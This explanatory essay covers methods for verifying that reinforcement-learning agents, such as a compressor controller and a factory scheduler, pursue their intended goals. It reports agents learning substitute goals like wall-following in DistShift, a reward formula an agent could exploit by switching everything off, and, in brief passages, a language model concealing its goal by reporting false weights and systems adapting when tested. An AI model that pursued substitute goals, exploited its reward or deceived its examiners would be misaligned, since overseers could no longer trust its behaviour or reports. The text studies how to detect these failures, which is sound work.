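A probe is an input that an examiner constructs to see how the policy responds. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, give an industrial example. Their agent controls three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. Two can vary their speed and one is either on or off. The agent sees the pressure, a forecast of demand for up to 25 seconds and the current level of each compressor. Its reward subtracts three costs:

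R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The pressure penalty applies when pressure exceeds a reference value. The switching penalty applies when the on-off compressor switches more often than its manufacturer allows.

The researchers fixed the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, some of them above the system's limit of 8 bar. At each pressure, they raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the agent increased output as the forecast rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor, and with three, output jumped as more machines started up, much as engineers would expect.

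Gradients at 800 random states and SHAP values at 120 both ranked pressure as the most influential input, generally followed by the nearest forecast. Low pressure and high forecast demand raised the output, while high pressure and low demand reduced it. In one three-compressor version, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the forecast, but the gradients did not.

The agent used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller on one representative day. Its result came from a simulation that used demand measured at the factory. The agent also trained entirely in simulation, and Bezold and colleagues don't report running it on the real compressors. They leave tests over more days to later work.

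Whether the probes could have exposed a wrong goal depends on which part of the reward the agent ignored.

| Cost | Would the probes show that an agent ignored it? |
|---|---|
| Pressure above the reference | Probably, because the agent might keep producing at 8.3 bar |
| Energy | Only in part, because keeping the pressure low also saves energy |
| Too much switching | Probably not, because the probes contain no record of recent switches |

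The SHAP analysis also misses switching between compressors, because it explains the sum of the three compressors' outputs, which does not change when one compressor replaces another.

For comparison, the researchers examined an agent after only five rounds of training and found that a compressor's level had the most influence, ahead of pressure and the forecast. SHAP can therefore reveal an agent that has learned very little, but the researchers did not try it on a well-trained agent with the wrong goal, which would be a much harder test. They did train agents with other reward weights. The overall control strategy stayed the same while the balance between energy, pressure and switching shifted, so probes that show only the overall strategy would miss a moderate error in the weights.

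The published formula contains no penalty for low pressure, so an agent could get the best possible score by switching everything off and letting the pressure fall. The trained agent instead raises output when pressure is low, presumably because the simulation enforced a minimum pressure in some other way. The researchers judged the agent by whether its behavior was physically plausible, which can't reveal a mismatch between the behavior and the formula.

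Bezold and colleagues also made some of their judgements after the results were in. In the SHAP analysis, the on-off compressor appeared to push total output down when it was switched off. They call this counterintuitive and offer a possible reason, but warn that it should be treated cautiously.

### A policy that people can read

Testing an agent in new situations reveals a wrong goal only if someone thinks of the right situation to test. If the policy is readable, people can examine the rule itself. One common readable form is a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses credit to customers who already have a loan, then to those with a low balance, and then to those below a certain age. A reader can see that the decision depends on these three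 facts and not on others, such as the customer's income.

Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, which usually improves a policy through many small adjustments. A tiny change to a threshold in a tree mostly changes no decisions, so the algorithm gets no signal about which direction to adjust it. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* with a method called SYMPOL. Each question in the tree has a strict yes-or-no answer when the policy acts, but the algorithm calculates adjustments as if the answers varied smoothly. After redundant branches were removed, the trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting both questions and final decisions.

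Marton and colleagues used the method on DistShift, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall to the corner where the goal always was.

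The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as one would expect from reading the tree. Neural-network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. After the researchers retrained the agent with these positions randomized, the new tree had rules for identifying the goal and moving to it, and the agent solved the altered grids.

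This is a clear case of inspection revealing a wrong goal before a test did. But it was an easy case, because the environment's designers had built it to test for this kind of failure and the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has shown that a reader without this knowledge would notice the problem, or would notice a similar one in a tree with several hundred nodes.

A tree for the factory would need suitable inputs. Each test in the tree compares one input with a threshold, so a tree with demand and stock duration as separate inputs can only approximate their ratio in steps. If the designers add criticality as an input, a reader can check directly whether the tree uses it. An agent that refills whatever runs out first would also be easy to recognise, because its tree would test stock often and demand rarely.

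### Scheduling with short programs

A policy can also be a short program. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, use such programs for job-shop scheduling, in which each job visits several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. Their system, ProRL, writes programs that choose among five standard dispatching rules, such as taking the job with the shortest processing time. It randomly changes a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version, and keeps the best one.

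One of the resulting programs begins with this condition:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations, respectively, that are available. The other three describe how evenly work is spread across machines and jobs. If the condition holds, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If not, it uses a second condition of the same kind to choose between the job with the fewest operations remaining and the one with the shortest processing time.

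Hu and colleagues measured how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones. The table gives the results for four problem sizes from one of their two main benchmarks.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural network choosing rules | ProRL | Best other neural method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 30 × 15 | 21.5% | 17.7% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
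| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

ProRL clearly beat a neural network that chose between the same five rules, but neural methods that build or improve whole schedules did better than ProRL for 13 of the 16 problem sizes in the two benchmarks. Using a readable policy therefore meant worse schedules in most cases, though the difference was smaller than many companies might expect.

These results don't show how a program performs in a new situation, because ProRL trained separately on each problem it was tested on. Training took about 22 minutes per problem in the benchmark above, so a factory could train a new program every week, but someone would then have to read each one.

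A planner may also be able to read a program without being able to predict its choices. Suppose LD is 0.2, AM and AO are 0.5, JD is 0.3 and ST is 0.6. The condition above then comes to −0.018, and the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. If AM falls to 0.4 because one more machine in ten is busy, the condition comes to 0.066, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. These two rules can favour very different jobs, and few planners would foresee the change from looking at the formula.

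A reader can be certain about what the program leaves out. For example, neither its three rules nor its condition takes setup effort into account. If a company used the program in a factory where changeovers matter, a reader would know at once that it does nothing specifically to avoid them. A feature chart for a neural network cannot provide the same certainty.

### When the readable policy is only a copy

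A company that already has a neural agent may prefer to extract a readable copy from it. The main objection is that the copy may behave differently from the original. Marton and colleagues compared neural networks with small and larger trees trained to imitate them and trees trained directly by SYMPOL. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | Copied tree, small | Copied tree, larger | Tree trained directly |
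|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| DistShift | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.939 |

In the pendulum and spacecraft tasks, the copies performed so much worse than the network that they can't be following the same policy. The larger trees came closer but had almost 300 nodes on average, which few people would want to read. Training a tree directly avoids the problem of copying, but the spacecraft result shows that a readable tree may be a worse controller.

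Veronese and colleagues extracted rules from two robots that fetch and deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse. Under one rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one square to the north. The researchers describe the rules as apparently meaningful, and a planner who read only the rules would probably have found them convincing. Yet at the end of training the rules accounted for just under 30 per cent of the robots' actions. The match was generally worse in larger warehouses, although the rules for loading a shelf continued to match well.

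A copy that matches every recorded decision can still have a different goal from the original. In DistShift, "follow the wall" and "go to the goal" fit the training data equally well, so the copying algorithm could produce a copy with either goal, regardless of which one the network had learned. The examiner should also compare the copy with the original in situations where the two goals require different actions.

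### Which situations a factory should construct

In CoinRun, the mazes and DistShift, the substitute goal worked in training because something stayed the same, such as the coin's position. A useful first step is therefore to list what hardly varied in the factory's training data and then vary it. The table gives four examples.

| Situation | How to construct it | Sign of a substitute goal |
|---|---|---|
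| Unusual product mix | Simulate a week in which products 2, 3 and 6 make up most of the demand | The agent keeps product 5 well stocked while stations wait for other products |
| Urgent demand for a rarely built product | In an otherwise ordinary week, let final assembly need product 3 within the hour | The agent continues its usual run |
| Conflict between the objectives | Let the product that is about to run out be the one with the most expensive changeover | The agent avoids the changeover and a station stands idle |
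| Different course of the week | Let final assembly start slowly and speed up later | The agent fills the buffer late in the week, as it did before, although stations are waiting |

Products 2, 3 and 6 deserve particular attention because their feature scores did not reliably indicate how the agent would react if one of them became urgent.

The conflicts should include cases where switching is the wrong choice. If switching quickly is right in every test, an agent that ignores setup effort will pass them all. The examiner can add states where a product looks urgent but the station can finish its current run without causing idle time. The switching-point test can then measure how far the agent's balance differs from the intended one.

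Some of the constructed weeks will be difficult for any agent. Some of the test mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues had no solution, so they used agents trained only on distinguishing mazes to indicate what was achievable. A factory could likewise train a reference agent on the constructed weeks. If the factory's agent leaves stations idle for 40 minutes and the reference agent for 38, the week was probably just hard. If the reference agent leaves no stations idle, the factory's agent has a fault, and its pattern of decisions may show whether it lacks skill or follows another goal.

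The company will probably want to add the constructed weeks to the training data, which is sensible if it keeps others back for testing. Otherwise the agent may learn to handle only those weeks.

An inaccurate copy can still help the examiner choose situations to test. If a decision tree copied from the agent never uses the demand for product 3, the agent may not use it either, or the copy may have left it out. The examiner can find out which by running the original network in a situation where product 3 is urgent.

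## What can be proved about an agent's objectives from its answers and actions?

A proof that an agent follows its designers' objectives would cover even situations that no examiner thought to test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask when a short list of questions can provide such a proof. They compare these questions to a driving test, because the test would be brief and the same for every agent.

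### What the test has to establish

Brown and colleagues call a policy π ε-aligned if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug using this gap between the best possible result and the policy's own, which is measured here by the human's reward. A policy that is aligned with ε = 0 therefore has no bugs in any state. Alignment in this sense depends only on what the policy achieves, so an agent with a strange goal is aligned if it acts as well as the best policy, and an agent that plans badly is misaligned even if it has exactly the intended goal.

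The ideal test is the smallest set of questions that keeps the probability of passing a misaligned agent and the probability of failing an aligned one below chosen limits. Exact verification requires ε = 0 and no false passes.

### Rewards that fit the behavior

Brown and colleagues' main results assume that the agent is rational, meaning that all its actions are optimal for some reward. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of terms the examiner knows. The factory's formula is a weighted sum of criticality, low stock and setup effort.

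The consistent reward set of a policy contains every reward for which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Brown and colleagues illustrate the set with a grid of white and grey cells, where the weights w₀ and w₁ are the rewards for visiting a cell of each colour.

An invented layout shows how such a set arises. A robot can reach its goal through one grey cell or by a detour through three white ones, and it takes the detour. Without discounting, this is optimal if

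w₁ ≤ 3w₀ and w₀ ≤ 0

The first condition makes the detour at least as good as the grey cell. The second makes reaching the goal at least as good as wandering on white cells. Suppose the human's weights are −1 for white and −10 for grey. These satisfy both conditions, but so do −2 and −7.

Belonging to this set is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. Weights of 0 for both colors also satisfy the conditions, but they make every policy optimal, so a robot with this reward might take the detour today and cross the grey cell tomorrow. Weights of 0 for white and −10 for grey are in the set too, but they give the robot no reason to reach the goal.

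Brown and colleagues therefore define the aligned reward set, which contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all also optimal for the human. In the example, replacing "≤" with "<" in both conditions removes the borderline cases.

For larger problems, the examiner compares each best action a in a state with each worse action b. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each reward term if the agent takes action a and then follows the human's best policy. An agent with weights w′ is aligned if, for every such comparison,

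w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The proof uses the inequalities, which mean that any single departure from the human's best policy leads to a worse result under the agent's own reward. A policy that no single departure can improve is optimal, and because every departure is strictly worse, the agent has no other optimal actions.

Suppose that the factory's designers give a minute of idle time and a unit of setup effort the same weight. Two invented states then restrict the agent's weights as follows:

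| Best choice | Alternative | Setup weight divided by idle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: 1 minute idle, 2 units of setup | Continue: 4 minutes idle, no setup | Below 1.5 |
| Continue: 2 minutes idle, no setup | Switch: 1 minute idle, 2 units of setup | Above 0.5 |

If these were the only restrictions, an agent that gave setup effort 1.4 times the weight of idle time would be exactly aligned, because exact alignment requires the same best decisions but not the same weights. A third state that required a ratio below 3 would add no further restriction, and Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such redundant conditions.

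Satisfying the inequalities proves that an agent is aligned, but an aligned agent can still violate them. Suppose products 5 and 8 are equally good choices and product 7 is worse. An agent that ranks them 5, 7, 8 always builds product 5, so it is aligned, but it violates the inequality that puts 8 above 7.

### What an agent's answers can prove

Brown and colleagues' main theorem covers four kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of reward terms and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. For the factory, k is 3, and d is 1 because nothing in the simulation is random.

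| What the agent reports | Questions needed | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a given state | At most k | 3 |
| Its value estimates for states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Grows logarithmically with the required precision | No fixed number |

With the second and third kinds of answer, the examiner can find the weights by solving linear equations, then check the inequalities. Each preference gives an inequality directly. The proof for preferences is looser because it shows only that randomly generated comparisons quickly approximate the aligned set, but the guarantee is exact once the comparisons rule out every misaligned reward.

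The theorem also assumes the answers are true. A language model trained to conceal its goal could report the weights the examiner wants to see.

### When the examiner sees only actions

If the examiner can only ask the agent what it would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible with any finite number of questions. Brown and colleagues prove this with a policy that chooses at random, which can give the right answer every time by chance. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong product 1 per cent of the time in some state has a 37 per cent chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. The chance falls to just under 5 per cent after 299 questions but never reaches zero.

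This result has a narrow scope. If the examiner can read the probability of every action and the number of states is finite, checking each state is enough. The factory's owner can read these probabilities from the network. But most of the inputs are continuous, so the examiner can't list every state, and in many states nobody knows the best action.

### A proof from two constructed environments

Despite the impossibility result, Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions about behavior can verify ε-alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward. But the agent must again be rational, and it must answer each question with its entire policy for an environment that the examiner has designed.

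The examiner first scales the human's reward so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The two environments differ only in the gamble's odds. In the first, the probability of reaching the best state is slightly lower than the current state's reward, so the agent should stay. In the second, it is slightly higher, so the agent should gamble. The margin in both is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor.

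Suppose γ is 0.9, ε is 1 and a state has a reward of 0.6. The margin is then 0.05. An agent that stays when the probability is 0.55 and gambles when it is 0.65 must assign the state a reward between those two numbers. If this holds for every state, the agent's reward is so close to the human's that its policy can lose at most ε in any environment with that reward.

The proof has a gap because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest reward, which is zero if the agent has the same reward everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it could pass both tests by chance. The theorem needs a condition that excludes constant rewards, such as the all-zero reward.

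The test also takes more work than "two questions" suggests. With 100 states, the examiner has to check 196 choices, two for each state except the best and the worst.

The factory agent couldn't take this test. A rational agent makes a new plan when the rules change, but a trained network keeps applying the policy it learned under the old ones. If "build product 8" now triggered a gamble, the network's 33 inputs wouldn't show it. The company could retrain the network under the new rules, but it would have to supply a reward, and the test would then measure that reward instead of the agent's original goal.

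### Grids and a simulated car

For agents that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues propose three ways to choose the test states. The critical-states method picks states where the best action is much better than the average action. The second method uses the sequences of states that would best teach the human's reward to a learner. The third uses the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities.

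The paper illustrates these methods on a small island where an agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary cell and 50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent here. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other that it prefers walking on land to entering the water. The inequality method also needs only two states, but the critical-states method uses many redundant questions.

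The researchers then tested 50 misaligned agents in random grids of different sizes. Asking for weights or preferences exposed all of them. The teaching method was almost perfect. The inequality method asked fewer questions but let more misaligned agents pass. The number of critical states grew with the size of the grid, even when the reward did not become more complex. All these agents were optimal for some weighted sum of the known terms, so the experiment shows how the tests perform when the assumptions hold.

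In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated human's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. Choosing from more than 50 answers improved the tests little. But they counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the human's on all the relevant questions from a set of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that a few preferences can predict many others, but it doesn't show that a car would drive well.

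A pilot study using real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, reached 72 per cent accuracy. Guessing would have achieved about 50 per cent, because the researchers had chosen a roughly balanced set of aligned and misaligned rewards. They classified a reward as aligned if one optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores how the car would behave in states it rarely reaches.

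### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, faces a general limit: different rewards can lead to exactly the same decisions. Suppose the factory adds a bonus that pays the agent for filling the buffer and takes the payment back as the buffer empties. If Φ(s) is the fill level in state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

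Over a whole run, the later terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this amount, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that better estimation methods can't remove the ambiguity, because the two rewards produce identical data.

How much remains unknown depends on the evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work this out for several sources, assuming unlimited data:

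| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of behavior | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of the same pieces without noise | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

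Noise in an agent's choices can help because the frequency of its mistakes indicates how much better one option is than another. This works only if the examiner has the right model of the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such models rarely fit people exactly.

Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. If the same policy is optimal under every remaining reward, computing that policy doesn't require knowing which reward is correct. Brown and colleagues' test therefore checks only whether the agent's reward belongs to the aligned set. So verification in a fixed environment may still be possible when many rewards fit the same behavior.

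Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent risk of causing a breakdown. One reward subtracts 10 points for each breakdown, and another subtracts 1 point whenever the agent takes the action. Both subtract an average of 1 point per action, so they lead to the same behavior. If new equipment cuts the risk to 1 per cent, the first reward subtracts only 0.1 points on average, while the second still subtracts 1. If the designers intended the first reward, an agent with the second would then avoid the action more than it should.

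Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on an action's result, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value for actions whose consequences have changed. A factory that replaces a machine therefore can't rely on a reward inferred from the old line, even if that reward predicted every past decision.

### Separating goals from competence

Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behavior. For example, each of these combinations could produce the same production schedule:

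| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action for its reward | Less idle time is better |
| Chooses the worst action for its reward | More idle time is better |
| Follows a fixed list of decisions and ignores its reward | Nothing matters |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each decision on that list |

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. Choosing the simplest explanation, the one that the shortest computer program can describe, can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. Programs for the last two rows need little more than the policy itself, and the second row only reverses two signs in the first.

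Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behavior is more complex than the degenerate ones, but their argument for this is weaker. They point out that a full account of human biases would be very long, but a long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behavior. The same argument would count against physics, since a "law" that lists every event also fits all the data. The reversed signs remain a problem even if this objection succeeds.

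"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational behavior. In the factory, the training history makes such assumptions easier to justify. Engineers know that the learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise a particular reward, and it is implausible that this produced a planner that always does the opposite of what its goal requires. But the history doesn't fully determine the goal, since an agent can learn a substitute that happened to match the intended goal during training.

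An examiner can apply the definition of ε-alignment without deciding whether a bad schedule comes from a wrong goal or poor planning, because the definition compares results. But the cause matters when the company wants to predict the agent's behavior in a new situation or repair the agent. Poor planning may call for more training, while a wrong goal may call for a different reward or different training situations.

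### Statistical guarantees and limits in recent work

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, take a statistical approach that doesn't require a rational agent. They represent the intended behavior as a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of failure, set of situations and maximum acceptable failure score. For the factory, one requirement could limit idle time in weeks with an unusual product mix. A system gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so good results in ordinary weeks can't offset failures in difficult ones.

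They then ask whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new ones drawn from the same collection. Their measure is the average squared amount by which the system exceeds the limits, with all scores between 0 and 1. To estimate the difference between new and training requirements to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their simplest method needs

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

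new requirements, rounded up, and 1/ε examples for each. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples in total, including those for the training requirements. An error of 0.1 is quite large, since complete failure on one requirement in ten would produce an average of 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of new requirements to about 350,000. A more elaborate method reduces the number of examples.

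Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that someone still has to choose requirements that capture what people want. Their guarantee also applies to an average over requirements, while Brown and colleagues' definition applies to every state.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite number of behavioral tests can't identify a system's underlying goal if the system adapts during evaluation. This is less of a concern for the factory agent, because none of its inputs indicates whether a week is a test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids very rapid growth in computing time in the worst case. The paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and a single scheduling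 network might be such a case.

### What this leaves for the factory network

The trained factory network fails to meet most of the conditions for an exact proof:

| Condition | The factory's agent |
|---|---|
| It acts optimally for some reward | Training produces imperfect policies, and agents trained on the same formula reached very different returns |
| Its reward is a weighted sum of known terms | The training formula is, but the network may have learned something else |
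| It can report its reward or preferences | It only scores eight possible actions |
| The examiner knows the best actions | In most states, nobody does |

Training may also have produced a network that estimates future return, but querying it would not show which goal the policy pursues. The network learned to predict the reward in the training formula, so its outputs would mostly reveal a formula the company already has.

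An approximate guarantee is more realistic. It needs a tolerance in the company's own units, such as one minute of avoidable idle time per week. The examiner can sometimes check this without knowing the best schedule. Idle time can't be negative, so if the agent's schedule leaves stations idle for 40 seconds in a week, at most 40 seconds were avoidable. Only weeks with more than a minute of idle time need a comparison with other schedules.

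Setup effort needs a different lower limit. If switching between two products directly never takes more effort than switching through a third, every schedule needs at least as much setup effort as the lowest-effort sequence that includes each required product once. With eight products, a computer can find that sequence by trying all 40,320 possibilities. The limit will often be far below what any schedule can achieve, because the small buffer forces the station to switch back to products it has already made.

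The examiner can test the agent on a large random sample of simulated weeks instead of checking every state. If the agent stays within the tolerance in all of 299 independent weeks, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent exceeds it in fewer than 1 per cent of such weeks. Allowing one failure raises the required number to 473. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, the company would need 2,995 weeks without a failure. If it retrains the agent after a failure, it has to start again with new weeks.

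The guarantee applies only to weeks like those in the sample, and only if the simulation represents the line accurately. It also doesn't bound the size of rare failures, so the company might set a separate limit for very long stoppages.

The company might be able to prove some narrower claims for every input in a given range. One example is the stock relation from metamorphic testing, that less stock of a product never makes the agent less likely to build it. The company could attempt such a proof with software for verifying neural networks. The proof would also cover states that haven't occurred in any simulated week.
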